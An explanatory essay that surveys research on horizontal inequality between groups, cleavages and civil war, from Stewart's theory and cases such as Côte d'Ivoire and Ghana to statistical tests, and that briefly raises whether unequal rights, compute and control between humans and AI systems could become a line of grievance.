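# Horizontal Inequality, Overlapping Cleavages and Conflict, with the Case of Humans and AI Systems

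## Unequal individuals, unequal groups and lines of division

Horizontal inequality is inequality between groups whose members share an identity, such as an ethnic group, a religious community or the people of a region. Vertical inequality, the more familiar kind, is inequality between individuals or households across a whole society. The development economist Frances Stewart brought both terms into wide use. *Horizontal Inequalities* (Stewart, 2002) describes ordinary statistics as vertical because they rank people and measure the gaps between them. Horizontal inequality includes differences in political and social position as well as income. Stewart hypothesized that severe gaps between culturally defined groups help distinguish violent societies from peaceful ones.

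The distinction matters most in the study of civil war. Fearon and Laitin (2002), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, counted roughly 122 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 and conservatively estimated that they killed 16.2 million people, about five times as many as died in wars between states in the same period. Yet if each country in each year is one observation, a civil war began in fewer than 2% of observations. Many countries with several ethnic or religious groups stay at peace for generations. Stewart mentions Tanzania, Uruguay, Costa Rica and Finland, which has a Swedish minority. Diversity by itself is therefore a poor explanation, so researchers have looked for a better one in how groups stand relative to one another.

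### Cleavages

Political scientists call a line of division of this sort a cleavage. In *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset*, Joel Selway (2010) borrows a broad definition, in which a cleavage divides individuals, groups or organisations between whom conflict may arise. Religion can therefore be a cleavage in a country where nobody has fought over it for a century. Left-handedness also divides people into two groups, but it is unlikely to be a cleavage anywhere. Selway also distinguishes a cleavage, such as religion, from the groups within it, such as Christians and Muslims. Everybody has a place on several cleavages, so one person can be Catholic, rural and a factory worker.

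Other scholars define "cleavage" more strictly. In the European literature that goes back to Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan's 1967 work on party systems, the classic cleavages are between centre and periphery, state and church, town and country, and employers and workers. In *Bringing Rokkan into the twenty-first century*, Crulli and Emanuele (2025) use a later, stricter definition from that tradition. A full cleavage, in their definition, requires a social division that people think important, a shared identity on at least one side, and an organisation, normally a party, that takes up the cause. They call a conflict with only the first two a latent cleavage.

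In their survey of seven Western European countries, 54 per cent of respondents who took the rural side in the conflict between town and country thought the conflict important, and 69 per cent identified with their side. But when asked which party could credibly represent rural interests, they chose "no party" more often than any party family. By this standard, the division is not a full cleavage, even though it is real to people on the rural side. Workers met all three conditions: 68 per cent called their conflict with employers important, 74 per cent identified with fellow workers, and they saw social democratic parties as their most credible representatives. The stricter definition suits settled democracies with party systems, while the broader one is more convenient for asking whether a conflict might arise at all. The three conditions are still useful, because a division can exist, and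 be very unequal, without anyone feeling it or organising around it.

Two cleavages are reinforcing when they coincide, so that a person's group on one predicts their group on the other, as when all northerners are Muslim and all southerners are Christian. They are cross-cutting when they are independent, as when the north and south have the same mix of Muslims and Christians. Older writers also called reinforcing cleavages overlapping, consolidated or superimposed. The distinction matters because people face the same opponents in every dispute when cleavages reinforce each other, but when cleavages cross, an opponent in one dispute is quite likely to be an ally in the next.

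### One hundred incomes, divided three ways

Wealth can be one of the coinciding lines, and this is where vertical inequality, between individuals, can differ from horizontal inequality, between groups. Imagine a society of 100 people in which fifty earn 10 and fifty earn 30, so the average income is 20. The usual measure of vertical inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. It equals the average income gap between two people picked at random (possibly the same person twice), divided by twice the average income. Half of the possible picks in this society have a gap of 0 because the incomes are equal, and the other half pair a poor person with a rich one, for a gap of 20. The average gap is therefore 10, and dividing it by twice the average income, 40, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25.

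Now suppose the same hundred people belong to two ethnic groups, A and B, of fifty each. Their incomes stay the same, and only the way rich and poor are divided between the groups varies.

| Arrangement | Group A | Group B | Average in A | Average in B | Gini, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 25 poor, 25 rich | 25 poor, 25 rich | 20 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Partly sorted | 40 poor, 10 rich | 10 poor, 40 rich | 14 | 26 | 0.25 |
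| Fully sorted | 50 poor | 50 rich | 10 | 30 | 0.25 |

The gap between the group averages grows from 0 to 12 and then to 20, the largest these incomes allow. The Gini coefficient does not change, because its formula uses only incomes and ignores group membership. In the first society the poor are split evenly between A and B, so a politician who wanted to rally them would have to recruit from both groups. In the last society the poor and group A are the same fifty people.

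Ethnicity and income are cross-cutting cleavages in the top row and reinforcing cleavages in the bottom row. Most real societies fall between the two, and Selway's cross-cuttingness index scores them from 0 (full overlap) to 1 (full independence).

The example takes the two groups as given, but people belong to many groups. FEPS's *What horizontal inequalities are and why they matter* points out that anyone measuring horizontal inequality must first decide which grouping to use. The hundred people in the bottom row might also live in two regions, each with 25 poor and 25 rich inhabitants. The same society would then have the greatest possible inequality between its ethnic groups and none between its regions.

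Stewart chooses which groups to compare by how hard they are to leave. Girls can choose whether to join the Girl Guides, so a gap between Guides and other girls is not much of a concern, whereas a Kikuyu in Kenya cannot decide to become a Luo. Where switching is easy, members of the worse-off group tend to move to the other until the gap closes, so a large and lasting inequality between groups is a sign that the boundary is hard to cross. Boundaries do shift over time, and Stewart concedes that any list of groups is somewhat arbitrary. She focuses on groups with fairly firm boundaries because each member's prospects are tied to those of the others.

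### Why the difference came to matter

For decades, research on inequality and violence relied mainly on the vertical measure. Many people had long expected unequal societies to be rebellious. In 1970 the political scientist Ted Gurr offered a psychological explanation, arguing that people turn to violence out of frustration when they perceive a gap between what they expect and what they can get. Selway (2017), in *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict*, recounts that Mark Lichbach reviewed 43 quantitative studies in 1989 and found conflicting results. Conflict rose with inequality in some studies, fell in others, and in others was highest or lowest at intermediate levels of inequality. Several found no relation. Few of the studies explained how discontented people overcome what economists call the collective-action problem, which arises here because rebellion is dangerous and each aggrieved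 person has good reason to stay at home and let others take the risk.

Two studies from the early 2000s then seemed to settle the question. *Greed and grievance in civil war*, by the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler (2004), compared grievance and opportunity as explanations of civil war. Grievance meant a shared perception of unjust treatment, and opportunity meant the conditions that make a rebellion feasible, such as money, recruits with little to lose, and a government too weak to stop the rebels. The study used data on 161 countries and 79 civil wars between 1960 and 1999. It divided the period into five-year episodes and compared those in which a war broke out with those that stayed peaceful.

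Vertical inequality was almost the same in the episodes that led to war and in the peaceful ones. The average Gini coefficient for income was 0.410 in the war episodes and 0.406 in the peaceful ones, and for land ownership it was 0.631 and 0.641 respectively. Neither measure was close to statistically significant once Collier and Hoeffler controlled for other factors. Average income differed much more, at 1,645 dollars a head in the war episodes and 4,219 in the peaceful ones.

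Poverty could lead to rebellion by creating either grievance or opportunity, and Collier and Hoeffler used inequality to help decide between the two. They reasoned that if rebels were protesting against low incomes, inequality should also matter a good deal, but they found no effect. They thought it more likely that joining a rebel army in a poor country costs a young man little in lost wages. They did not call rebels criminals, because nobody can observe motives in this kind of data and grievances may be so common that they exist nearly everywhere. But they concluded that rebels' motives may have little to do with how unequal a society is, which political rights it grants, or how its people divide by ethnicity and religion.

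The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin reached a similar result with their own list of wars. The Gini coefficient had no detectable effect on the outbreak of civil war, either alone or alongside other variables. Income again had a strong effect. A country at the tenth percentile of income had a 17.7 per cent chance of a civil war starting within a decade, compared with less than 1 per cent for a country at the ninetieth. Fearon and Laitin read low income mainly as a mark of a weak state, with poor policing and few roads into the countryside. Most of the wars in their data were insurgencies, which a few hundred or a few thousand guerrillas in small bands can keep going. They did not deny that grievances motivate guerrillas, but thought grievances "too common to distinguish the cases where civil war breaks out".

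These null results rest on limited data. Fearon and Laitin had inequality figures for only 108 countries, of poor quality, and claimed only that there seemed to be no powerful relationship across countries. Collier and Hoeffler's test of income inequality included only 41 of the 79 wars, because the others lacked data on at least one variable. As Fearon and Laitin observed of an earlier version of that work, the gaps are unlikely to be random, since economic statistics tend to be missing for countries that are poor and at war.

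The larger difficulty is that the main measures used by both pairs of researchers cannot distinguish the evenly mixed society from the fully sorted one in the table of a hundred incomes. They measured ethnicity mainly through an index of fractionalisation, which is the probability that two people picked at random come from different ethnic groups. With two groups of fifty, that probability is one half, however the rich and the poor are spread between them. A statistical model using the Gini coefficient and the fractionalisation index would therefore receive the same figures, 0.25 and 0.5, for both societies. If the sorted society were far more prone to war, the model could not show this.

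The political scientist Gudrun Østby (2013) draws the same lesson from the literature as a whole in *Inequality and political violence*. She attributes the long run of null results largely to researchers measuring differences between individuals when the relevant differences lay between groups. Group differences matter because an armed movement needs a shared identity to recruit fighters and keep them loyal.

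Some findings in the two studies do concern groups. Fearon and Laitin also tested whether governments that discriminated against minority languages or religions faced more civil wars, and found that they did not, which counts against the view that unequal treatment of groups is what matters. Collier and Hoeffler's main model, however, supported only one indicator of grievance, and only weakly, but it was about groups. War was somewhat more likely where a single ethnic group made up between 45 and 90 per cent of the population. Neither study measured income gaps between ethnic groups. Their results gave good grounds to doubt that the gap between rich and poor individuals predicts civil war, but their broader conclusion, that grievance explains little, went further than that.

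The same concepts apply to the line between all humans and all AI systems, which none of these researchers considered. The goods at stake would be rights, compute and control. Rights are what the law allows a party to own, refuse or take to court. Compute is the hardware and running time that AI systems need for training and operation. Control is the power to decide what a system does, to alter it and to shut it down. Would an unequal split of these goods make the human/AI line the main source of grievance, for humans or for AI systems, ahead of the existing divisions among humans?

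## Frances Stewart's theory of horizontal inequality

Stewart built her theory over about ten years. In *Crisis Prevention*, Stewart (2000) argued that civil wars are normally fought between groups united by a cultural identity such as ethnicity or religion, and that inequality between the groups is the basis of their hostility. She expanded the argument in UNU-WIDER's *2001 WIDER Annual Lecture* (2001), which she gave that December and published early in 2002 with nine case studies. She then directed CRISE, an Oxford research centre that studied eight countries in West Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Its main results appeared in a 2008 book, whose chapters circulated in draft in 2007, and in a 2010 review of findings.

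The political scientist Susan Woodward traced the idea of horizontal inequality to a reaction against Paul Collier's research team at the World Bank, which had found no link between inequality and rebellion. She was speaking in a public discussion with Stewart, transcribed in the International Peace Institute's *Horizontal Inequalities and Conflict* (2010). Stewart placed the idea between two other views. Some writers blamed ancient hatreds or a clash of civilisations, and many economists blamed individuals who hoped to profit from war. In her view, culture binds people together, while politics and economics give them something to fight about. She quotes the anthropologist Abner Cohen, who observed that people joke about the strange customs of other ethnic groups but do not fight over customs alone. When they do fight, it is nearly always over power or wealth.

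### Four dimensions

In *Horizontal inequalities and conflict*, Stewart (2007) defines horizontal inequalities as "inequalities in economic, social or political dimensions or cultural status between culturally defined groups". Her main illustration is South Africa under apartheid, an extreme case.

Economic inequality concerns what groups own and earn and which jobs they hold. In 1980 black South Africans had 8 per cent of the income per head of white South Africans. Social inequality concerns services such as schools, clinics and housing, and the health and education that result. The South African state spent 14 times as much on each white student as on each black one. Political inequality concerns power at every level, from the cabinet down to the local police. White South Africans held every cabinet post and 94 per cent of senior civil service jobs. Cultural status is the standing that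 a state and society give to each group's language, religion, holidays and customs. Peru and Guatemala, for example, at times openly discriminated against indigenous languages. Stewart's lecture included only the first three dimensions. Her colleagues Arnim Langer and Graham Brown introduced cultural status later, after the centre's researchers repeatedly found grievances about it.

An advantage in one dimension tends to produce advantages in the others. In Burundi in the 1990s, half of government investment went to the area around Bujumbura, the home of the Tutsi elite who held power. Poor families get less schooling, which keeps the next generation poor. The goods that matter differ from place to place. Land is critical in Zimbabwe, but Stewart remarked that it hardly matters in Northern Ireland, where housing and jobs matter a great deal.

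### Groups that people make and then believe in

Inequality between groups can be measured only if the groups last long enough to compare, and most anthropologists doubt that ethnic groups are fixed. An older school, the primordialists, thought people acquire an ethnic identity at birth and keep it. Stewart rejects this because groups visibly change. Some historians argue that colonial rulers largely invented the distinction between Hutus and Tutsis for administrative convenience. During Nigeria's civil war of 1967 to 1970, a community called the Iwerri decided that they were not Igbo after all. Instrumentalists think leaders cultivate ethnicity to win power or wealth, and social constructivists study how leaders, the media and others draw and redraw the boundaries between ethnic groups. Stewart calls her own position broadly constructivist.

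Stewart can still treat groups as units because people come to believe in boundaries that were drawn for political reasons. The anthropologist David Turton, whom she quotes, pointed out that ethnicity is an effective political tool only because those who invoke it regard it as primordial. An identity that leaders promoted in one generation can therefore motivate people in the next. Leaders also need people to have something in common already, such as a language, a territory or similar hardships. In Malaysia, at least 17 distinct peoples came to share a single identity, Orang Asli, in protest against colonial and later discrimination. In Peru, about half the population could in principle unite as indigenous, but differences of language, history and location have made that unlikely. Outsiders can also impose a boundary regardless of what the people inside it feel, as the Nazis did when they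 decided who was a Jew.

Brazil fits Stewart's expectation that conflict is less likely where the boundaries between groups are loose. In 1996 black families there had 43 per cent of the income of white families, a gap at least as large as in the United States, yet Brazil had no comparable race riots. Stewart suggests that race in Brazil is too fluid for people to organise around. Intermarriage is common, and 43 per cent of Brazilians counted as mixed race in 1991.

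### The hypotheses

The most general of the opening chapter's four hypotheses is that conflict is more likely where groups are very unequal in political power, economic position, or both. This resembles Ted Gurr's idea of relative deprivation, but Stewart (2010), in *Horizontal inequalities as a cause of conflict*, points out that in her theory the richer group may also start the violence, because it fears losing what it has. Tutsis in Burundi attacked poorer Hutus, and the relatively rich region of Biafra began the Nigerian civil war by trying to secede.

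Another hypothesis is that denying a group cultural recognition provokes it, while granting recognition helps keep the peace. Insults to a group's symbols can also trigger violence that other grievances have made likely, as happened when Hindu activists destroyed the Babri Mosque at Ayodhya in India.

Stewart also expects mobilisation to be more likely when inequalities are widening. Sri Lanka, one of her nine cases, shows that a measure of the size of the gap between groups can miss one group's rapid loss of position. The Tamil minority had done well under British rule, and the Sinhalese majority used its power after independence to catch up. Between 1963 and 1973 the income gap between the two groups disappeared, so by that measure inequality was falling. But the government also made Sinhalese the official language and introduced quotas for university places, and only 8 per cent of the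 23,000 teachers it recruited from 1971 to 1974 were Tamils. Civil war followed in the early 1980s.

The remaining hypothesis, on consistency, has had the most influence on later work. Stewart calls inequalities consistent when they run in the same direction, so that the group with less wealth also has less power. In the language of cleavages, wealth and power then reinforce each other and the group boundary. She expects political mobilisation to be especially likely when inequalities are consistent, because rebellion needs both leaders and followers, who usually want different things.

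Leaders mainly want office. Stewart explained at the International Peace Institute that leaders with a place in government are satisfied and have little reason to start a rebellion, while those shut out may see violence as the only way in. Leaders also control the money, contacts and sometimes soldiers that a rebellion needs, and they can persuade people that a shared religion or ethnicity is under attack. Ordinary members care more about jobs, land, housing and schools, and about how their group fares compared with others. If they are badly off, a leader who blames the government will find support. Stewart, Brown and Langer (2007), in *Major findings and conclusions on the relationship between horizontal inequalities and conflict*, stress that most serious conflicts are organised, so neither angry leaders nor angry followers are enough alone. This partly answers the collective-action problem,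 since leaders can pay, protect and coordinate people who would otherwise stay at home, but it does not explain why any particular person takes the risk.

### When power and wealth are in different hands

Economic and political inequalities can also favour different groups. If a poor group has power, its leaders enjoy the benefits of office and can hand out favours, and its members can hope that the government will improve their lives. Stewart gives Malaysia, northern Nigeria and South Africa after apartheid as examples. If a rich group is excluded from power, its leaders may be resentful, but their followers have less to complain about. She thinks this was true of the Kikuyu in Kenya under President Daniel arap Moi.

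Stewart and colleagues report a comparison of two Nigerian cities, violent Warri and more peaceful Calabar, by Ukoha Ukiwo, a contributor to the book. Warri had both political and economic inequality. In Calabar, some group leaders felt excluded and tried to rally support, but the people they appealed to felt well treated and did not respond.

The theory implies, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge, that a government can often prevent conflict by giving a poor group's leaders a share of power while doing little for its members. Malaysia's Indian minority, for example, has a party in the governing coalition, but pockets of severe poverty remain. Stewart and colleagues consider this kind of peace unsatisfactory and expect new leaders eventually to challenge those who deliver nothing.

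The nine cases in the 2001 lecture support the consistency hypothesis less clearly. In the table, South Africa appears twice because power changed hands.

| Case | Poorer group | Group in power | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiapas, Mexico | Indigenous people | Non-indigenous Mexicans | Armed rising in 1994 |
| Northern Ireland | Catholics | Protestants | Violent conflict from the late 1960s |
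| South Africa under apartheid | Black majority | White minority | Armed rebellion from 1976 |
| United States | Black Americans | White Americans | Periodic riots |
| Brazil | Black Brazilians | White Brazilians | High crime, no race riots |
| South Africa after apartheid | Black majority | Black majority | End of political violence, high crime |
| Malaysia | Malays and other indigenous groups | Malays and other indigenous groups | Riots in 1969, little violence since |
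| Uganda before 1986 | Northerners | Mostly northerners | State violence and civil war |
| Sri Lanka | Sinhalese, at first | Sinhalese | Civil war from the early 1980s |
| Fiji | Indigenous Fijians, by income though not by land | Indigenous Fijians | Coups against Indian-led governments |

In the top five cases in the table, the poorer group was also excluded from power, and three had armed conflicts. In the bottom five, the poorer group governed, and two had civil wars while Fiji had coups. The difference is small, but Stewart concluded in the lecture that the form of violence differs. Poor and excluded groups tend to protest or rebel, whereas a poor group in power may use the state against a richer one. Sri Lanka fits the consistency hypothesis better than the table suggests, because by the time of the war the Tamils had lost ground in both politics and public employment.

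Uganda is harder to fit to the theory. Northerners controlled the army and government for most of the period from independence to 1986, although average incomes in the centre and south were about twice as high as in the north. The rebels who overthrew them were based in these richer regions and took up arms after a rigged election. Their leader, Yoweri Museveni, said they were fighting murder and tribalism. Whatever the rebels' motives, a relatively rich population supported them, and its prosperity did not make it accept exclusion from power.

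### Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire

In *Political inequalities*, a chapter of the same book, Langer (2007) tests the consistency hypothesis on two neighbours, Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. They have similar populations, climates, economies and mixtures of ethnic groups, and both have a poor north and a richer south. Yet Côte d'Ivoire had a civil war between north and south in 2002, while Ghana has had no national conflict of that kind.

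The economic gaps were large in both countries. In Côte d'Ivoire in 1985, people in the northern savannah spent on average 178,000 CFA francs a year, compared with 634,000 in Abidjan, the main southern city. The savannah had 19 per cent of the country's citizens but 57 per cent of its poorest tenth. In Ghana, according to Stewart and colleagues, child mortality in the Northern Region was three times that of Greater Accra, the region around the capital, and access to health services was less than a quarter of the level there.

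Langer's census figures show a sharper religious contrast between north and south in Ghana than in Côte d'Ivoire. Muslims made up 43 per cent of people in northern Ghana and 10 per cent in the south, while the Ivorian figures were 50 and 35 per cent. Langer nevertheless describes the religious divide as much less pronounced in Ghana, because Christians and followers of traditional religions together outnumber Muslims in its north. The gap was smaller in Côte d'Ivoire largely because of migration. Many northern Ivorians had moved south to work on cocoa and coffee farms, and so had immigrants from Burkina Faso, Mali and Guinea, most of them Muslim. By 1998 foreigners were about a quarter of the Ivorian population, and half of them had been born in the country. Islam gave the northern Ivorian groups something in common, but it also made it easier for southern politicians to treat northerners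 and foreigners as the same people.

Félix Houphouët-Boigny, president of Côte d'Ivoire from 1960 to 1993, kept the peace partly by sharing government offices among the ethnic groups. When northerners complained about their poverty in 1974, he toured the region and launched an investment programme worth about 20 billion CFA francs. Cocoa and coffee prices then fell, the money ran out, and the gap between north and south was as wide in the mid-1980s as ten years earlier. Northern leaders still had places in government, and there was no rebellion.

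Langer measured this inclusion by dividing each group's share of government posts by its share of the population, so a score of 1 means proportional representation. The table also includes the Baoulé, the ethnic group of Houphouët-Boigny and his successor, Henri Konan Bédié.

| Government | President or head of state | Northerners | Baoulé |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1986 | Houphouët-Boigny | 0.93 | 1.45 |
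| October 1989 | Houphouët-Boigny | 0.55 | 1.21 |
| November 1991 | Houphouët-Boigny | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| August 1998 | Bédié | 0.47 | 1.86 |
| January 2000 | Robert Gueï | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| January 2001 | Laurent Gbagbo | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| August 2002 | Gbagbo | 0.38 | 0.77 |

Northerners had already lost many posts by 1989, so the decline began before Houphouët-Boigny died. In 1990, however, he made a northerner, Alassane Ouattara, prime minister, and Ouattara in effect ran the government as the president's health failed. Resentment was still growing. An anonymous Charter of the North that circulated in 1992 demanded more recognition for Islam, less regional inequality and an end to favouritism towards the Baoulé in public jobs. Many Muslims also took offence at the enormous basilica that Houphouët-Boigny had built in his home town, allegedly for about 600 million dollars.

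Bédié, who took over in December 1993, faced a new party with its main support in the north and Ouattara as its likely candidate. He responded with a doctrine called *Ivoirité*, or "Ivorianness". A new electoral code required a presidential candidate to have two Ivorian parents and to have lived in the country for the previous five years, which kept Ouattara out of the 1995 election. It also cast doubt on the citizenship of northerners in general. Meanwhile Bédié filled the government and the army's senior ranks with Baoulé.

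A military coup removed Bédié in 1999. General Gueï took over and at first formed a balanced government, but he too turned to *Ivoirité*, and Ouattara was again unable to stand in the 2000 election. Gbagbo won and gave northerners the smallest share of posts in Langer's data. In September 2002 soldiers and exiled officers attacked three cities, and within weeks they held the north. The rebels complained about land laws, identity cards, the rules for presidential candidates and southern domination. By 2007 the conflict had killed an estimated 10,000 people.

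Ghana's northern leaders had no comparable experience. Since 1993, southern presidents have by informal custom had northern vice-presidents. Stewart and colleagues also point to the state's efforts to recognise different religions, languages and customs equally, and to boarding schools that brought together future leaders from across the country. Northern Ghanaians remained poor, but their politicians had a stake in the political system.

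The timing in Côte d'Ivoire is better evidence than the contrast with Ghana. The economic gap persisted for decades without a war, and war came after northern leaders lost their political position and northerners lost their standing as citizens. But much else changed in those years. The economy had shrunk during the 1980s, competition for farmland had set locals against migrants, and the country had held its first competitive presidential election in 1990. Soldiers also had their own grievances. The 1999 coup began over pay, and the 2002 rising began over a plan to demobilise troops whom Gueï had recruited.

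Ghana also differs in ways that have little to do with inclusion. Its largest northern group, the Mole-Dagbani, consists of about 15 peoples, some of whom cannot understand one another's languages and have fought each other. It would have been difficult for a leader to unite the north against the south. The main ethnic rivalry in Ghana's national politics has been between the Ashanti and the Ewe, whose home areas have similar access to education and public amenities. Economic inequality did not create that rivalry, but the lack of a large gap may help explain why it stayed mostly peaceful.

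McCauley (2013), in *Economic Development Strategies and Communal Violence in Africa*, compares the same two countries and emphasises economic policy. He finds communal violence more likely when a development strategy makes identity groups compete for resources and has no means of co-opting those who lose out. Langer also gives weight to co-opting the disadvantaged, so the two accounts are partly compatible. But McCauley traces the violence to how the state promoted growth, and two countries are too few to decide between the explanations.

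### What cases can establish

Stewart chose the nine cases in her lecture because they had severe horizontal inequalities. They can show how inequality might lead to violence, but without more equal societies for comparison they cannot show that it makes violence more likely. She also suggests that trouble starts when the poorer group has 70 per cent or less of what the richer group has, but finding that threshold would require cases on both sides of it. The outcomes also range so widely, from crime in Brazil to civil war in Sri Lanka, that almost any unequal society could count as some kind of confirmation.

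The later research programme had a better design because, in each of its three regions, it included a country that had avoided serious national conflict (Ghana, Bolivia and Malaysia) as well as countries that had not. Stewart and colleagues found that Ghana and Bolivia were peaceful despite large social and economic gaps, and they claim only that such gaps raise the risk of conflict. But the researchers already knew whether each country had avoided conflict when they chose it and when they decided which of its many features to emphasise.

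Hindsight also affects the choice of groups. Stewart writes that the relevant groups are usually obvious in practice, and that where they are not, as in Brazil, inequality between them may matter less. That may be right, but it protects the theory from contrary evidence, because whenever an unequal society stays peaceful, one can always say that its group boundaries were the wrong kind. Peru and Guatemala did have wars, but the rebels spoke of class and ideology, and some of their prominent leaders were not indigenous. Stewart and colleagues still think group inequality underlay those wars, since indigenous people were willing to join the rebels and government forces killed them in large numbers. Their reading is reasonable, but someone listing Peru's politically important groups before the war might well have listed classes. A fair test has to choose the groups by a rule that doesn't depend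 on what happened later.

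## Does inequality between groups predict civil war?

A statistical test of Stewart's theory needs a fixed rule for choosing the groups and a figure for how rich each group is. For a long time researchers had neither. Selway dates the first quantitative study to 1976, when Walter Barrows compared 32 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Barrows scored each country's ethnic inequality himself, on a scale from 1 to 9, and found that it was correlated with communal violence, riots and strikes but not with military coups. In the 1990s Ted Gurr's Minorities at Risk project classified 233 communal groups in 93 countries. Most of the disadvantaged groups had taken some kind of action, from peaceful protest to rebellion. But the project covered only minorities that had already mobilised or suffered discrimination, so it left out many of the quiet groups needed for a fair comparison.

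### Household surveys

Østby (2008), in *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict*, compared ethnic groups in developing countries by their schooling and by whether households owned goods such as a radio, refrigerator or bicycle. The data came from household interviews in the Demographic and Health Surveys. Civil war was more likely where groups differed widely in schooling, but the evidence for differences in possessions was weaker. A companion study of 55 developing countries also linked group inequality to conflict.

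In 2009, Østby published a study of regions within sub-Saharan Africa with Ragnhild Nordås and Jan Ketil Rød. Later writers disagree about what it found. Selway lists it as showing no effect on the outbreak of civil war, but the political scientists Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch cite it as evidence that both economic and social gaps drive conflict, and consider that evidence firmer than her earlier work.

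The surveys have their own limits. They don't cover rich countries, only some record ethnicity or location, and a small group may have only a handful of respondents. If poor people overstate what they own and rich people understate it, the gap between groups will look smaller than it is.

### Wealth from a map

Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, avoided population surveys and produced the first worldwide comparison. They started with a list of 733 ethnic groups in 155 countries, compiled from a survey of experts. A group qualified if at least one organisation promoted its interests in national politics or if it suffered political discrimination. This rule does not refer to violence, so it is fairer than choosing groups case by case, but the experts who applied it knew which groups had fought.

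A second dataset mapped the outline of the area where each group lived. The economist William Nordhaus had estimated economic output in 1990 for a grid of cells covering the world, each one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. Cederman and colleagues laid the outlines over this grid, added up the output inside each outline, and divided it by the group's population. Where an outline cut through a cell, they split the cell's output according to how many people lived in each square, about five kilometres wide, within the cell.

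In Yugoslavia, the method rated Slovenes and Croats as rich and the Albanians of Kosovo as among the poorest groups. In Sudan, it rated the southern and western groups as the poorest. Both results match what specialists would expect.

The experts also coded each group's access to the presidency, the cabinet and senior posts in the administration and army. Groups that shared national power counted as included, and those with no share counted as excluded, even if they ran their own region. Cederman and colleagues dropped groups that ruled alone or nearly alone, because by definition they could not rebel against themselves.

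A conflict was attributed to a group if a rebel organisation claimed to fight at least partly in the group's name and a significant number of the group's members took part. Each observation was one group in one year, from 1991 to 2005. The full sample had 6,438 of these group-years and 52 outbreaks of conflict. The map method is unreliable for very small groups, so the main models included only groups of at least 500,000 people, which left 3,967 group-years and 42 outbreaks.

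### What a gap does to the odds

The main measure of inequality is

[ln(g/G)]²

where g is output per head for the group, G is the average for all groups in the country, and ln is the natural logarithm. The score is 0 for a group at the average and rises as the group moves away from it in either direction. A group with half the average income scores the same as a group with twice the average.

If the hundred people who earn 10 or 30 are fully sorted into groups by income, group A averages 10, group B averages 30 and the national average is 20. For group A, g/G is 0.5, its logarithm is −0.69 and the square of that is 0.48. The main model's coefficient on this score is 1.73, and 1.73 × 0.48 is 0.83. Raising e to that power gives 2.3, so group A's odds of conflict are 2.3 times those of a similar group at the national average.

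| Arrangement | Group | Average income | [ln(g/G)]² | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | A and B | 20 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Partly sorted | A | 14 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| Partly sorted | B | 26 | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| Fully sorted | A | 10 | 0.48 | 2.3 |
| Fully sorted | B | 30 | 0.16 | 1.3 |

Unlike the Gini coefficient, this measure distinguishes between the three arrangements. Because it uses a square, the risk rises slowly at first and then steeply. Groups A and B, at 10 and 30, are equally far from the average of 20 in money, but B scores lower because 30 is only one and a half times 20, while 20 is twice 10.

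Political exclusion has a coefficient of 1.17, which means it multiplies the odds of civil war by 3.2. If group A were both poor and excluded, its odds would be about 7.4 times those of an included group with average wealth. Cederman and colleagues found no sign that either effect depended on the other.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a group with a 1 per cent chance of conflict in a given year has odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 2.3 raises the chance to about 2.3 per cent, and multiplying them by 7.4 raises it to about 7 per cent. When an event is rare, multiplying its odds multiplies its probability by nearly the same factor, but the difference grows as the event becomes more likely. A group with a 50 per cent chance of conflict has odds of 1, and multiplying those odds by 2.3 raises the chance to only about 70 per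 cent.

Even at the higher risk, most groups would avoid war over fifteen years. A group with a 1 per cent risk each year has a 14 per cent chance of at least one outbreak in that time. At 2.3 per cent a year, the chance is 29 per cent.

### Richer groups

The squared logarithm does not show whether a group is richer or poorer than average, so Cederman and colleagues also measured rich and poor groups separately. The low ratio is G/g for groups below the average and 0 for all others. The high ratio is g/G for groups above the average and 0 for all others. In the sorted society, group A has a low ratio of 2, and group B has a high ratio of 1.5.

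Both ratios were associated with more conflict, with coefficients of 1.13 and 1.09. These imply that group A's odds of conflict are about 3.1 times those of a group just below the average, and group B's are about 1.7 times those of a group just above it. Both multipliers are larger than those from the squared measure, so the estimated size of the effect depends a good deal on the formula.

Slovenes and Croats, who fought to leave Yugoslavia in 1991, are the clearest examples of rich groups in the data. People in rich regions may feel that they are paying for poorer ones. Oil could also have explained the pattern, since wells raise a region's measured output whether or not its people receive the money. But when Cederman and colleagues subtracted oil, the coefficient for rich groups rose to 1.51.

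A later review, *Horizontal inequality and armed conflict* (2018), found solid support for a link between inequality and conflict only among relatively deprived groups. In a 2026 review in *Inequality, Culture, and Violence*, Hillesund and Østby judge the statistical evidence on economically advantaged groups less certain than the evidence on disadvantaged ones.

### How far 42 outbreaks can go

The 42 outbreaks are a small sample, and not all of them are independent. They involve only 34 groups, because eight groups appear twice, including the Chechens, the East Timorese and the northerners of Côte d'Ivoire. Six of the outbreaks were in Afghanistan. Cederman and colleagues allowed for similarities within countries when they calculated their margins of error. Within those margins, the multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.0 for group A and from about 1.7 to 6.3 for exclusion.

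The estimate also depends on the sample. The coefficient on inequality drops from about 1.7 to 0.67 when the smallest groups are included, and to 0.66 when the analysis starts in 1946 instead of 1991. Either figure would multiply group A's odds by about 1.4 instead of 2.3. Cederman and colleagues have good reasons to prefer the larger estimate, because errors in measuring tiny groups, or in projecting 1990 incomes back over four decades, tend to hide a real effect. Still, the direction of the result is much better established than its size. It held without extreme cases such as the Chechens and the Ijaw of Nigeria, and when each group counted only once for the whole period from 1992 to 2005.

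The wealth figures all date from 1990, since the grid's updates for 1995 and 2000 only adjust them for population. Cederman and colleagues defend using a single year by arguing that gaps between regions change slowly, as time series from Yugoslavia and India suggest. One year of data may be enough to compare groups, but it cannot test Stewart's hypothesis that mobilisation is more likely when gaps are widening. It would also miss a rapid shift like the one in Sri Lanka before its civil war.

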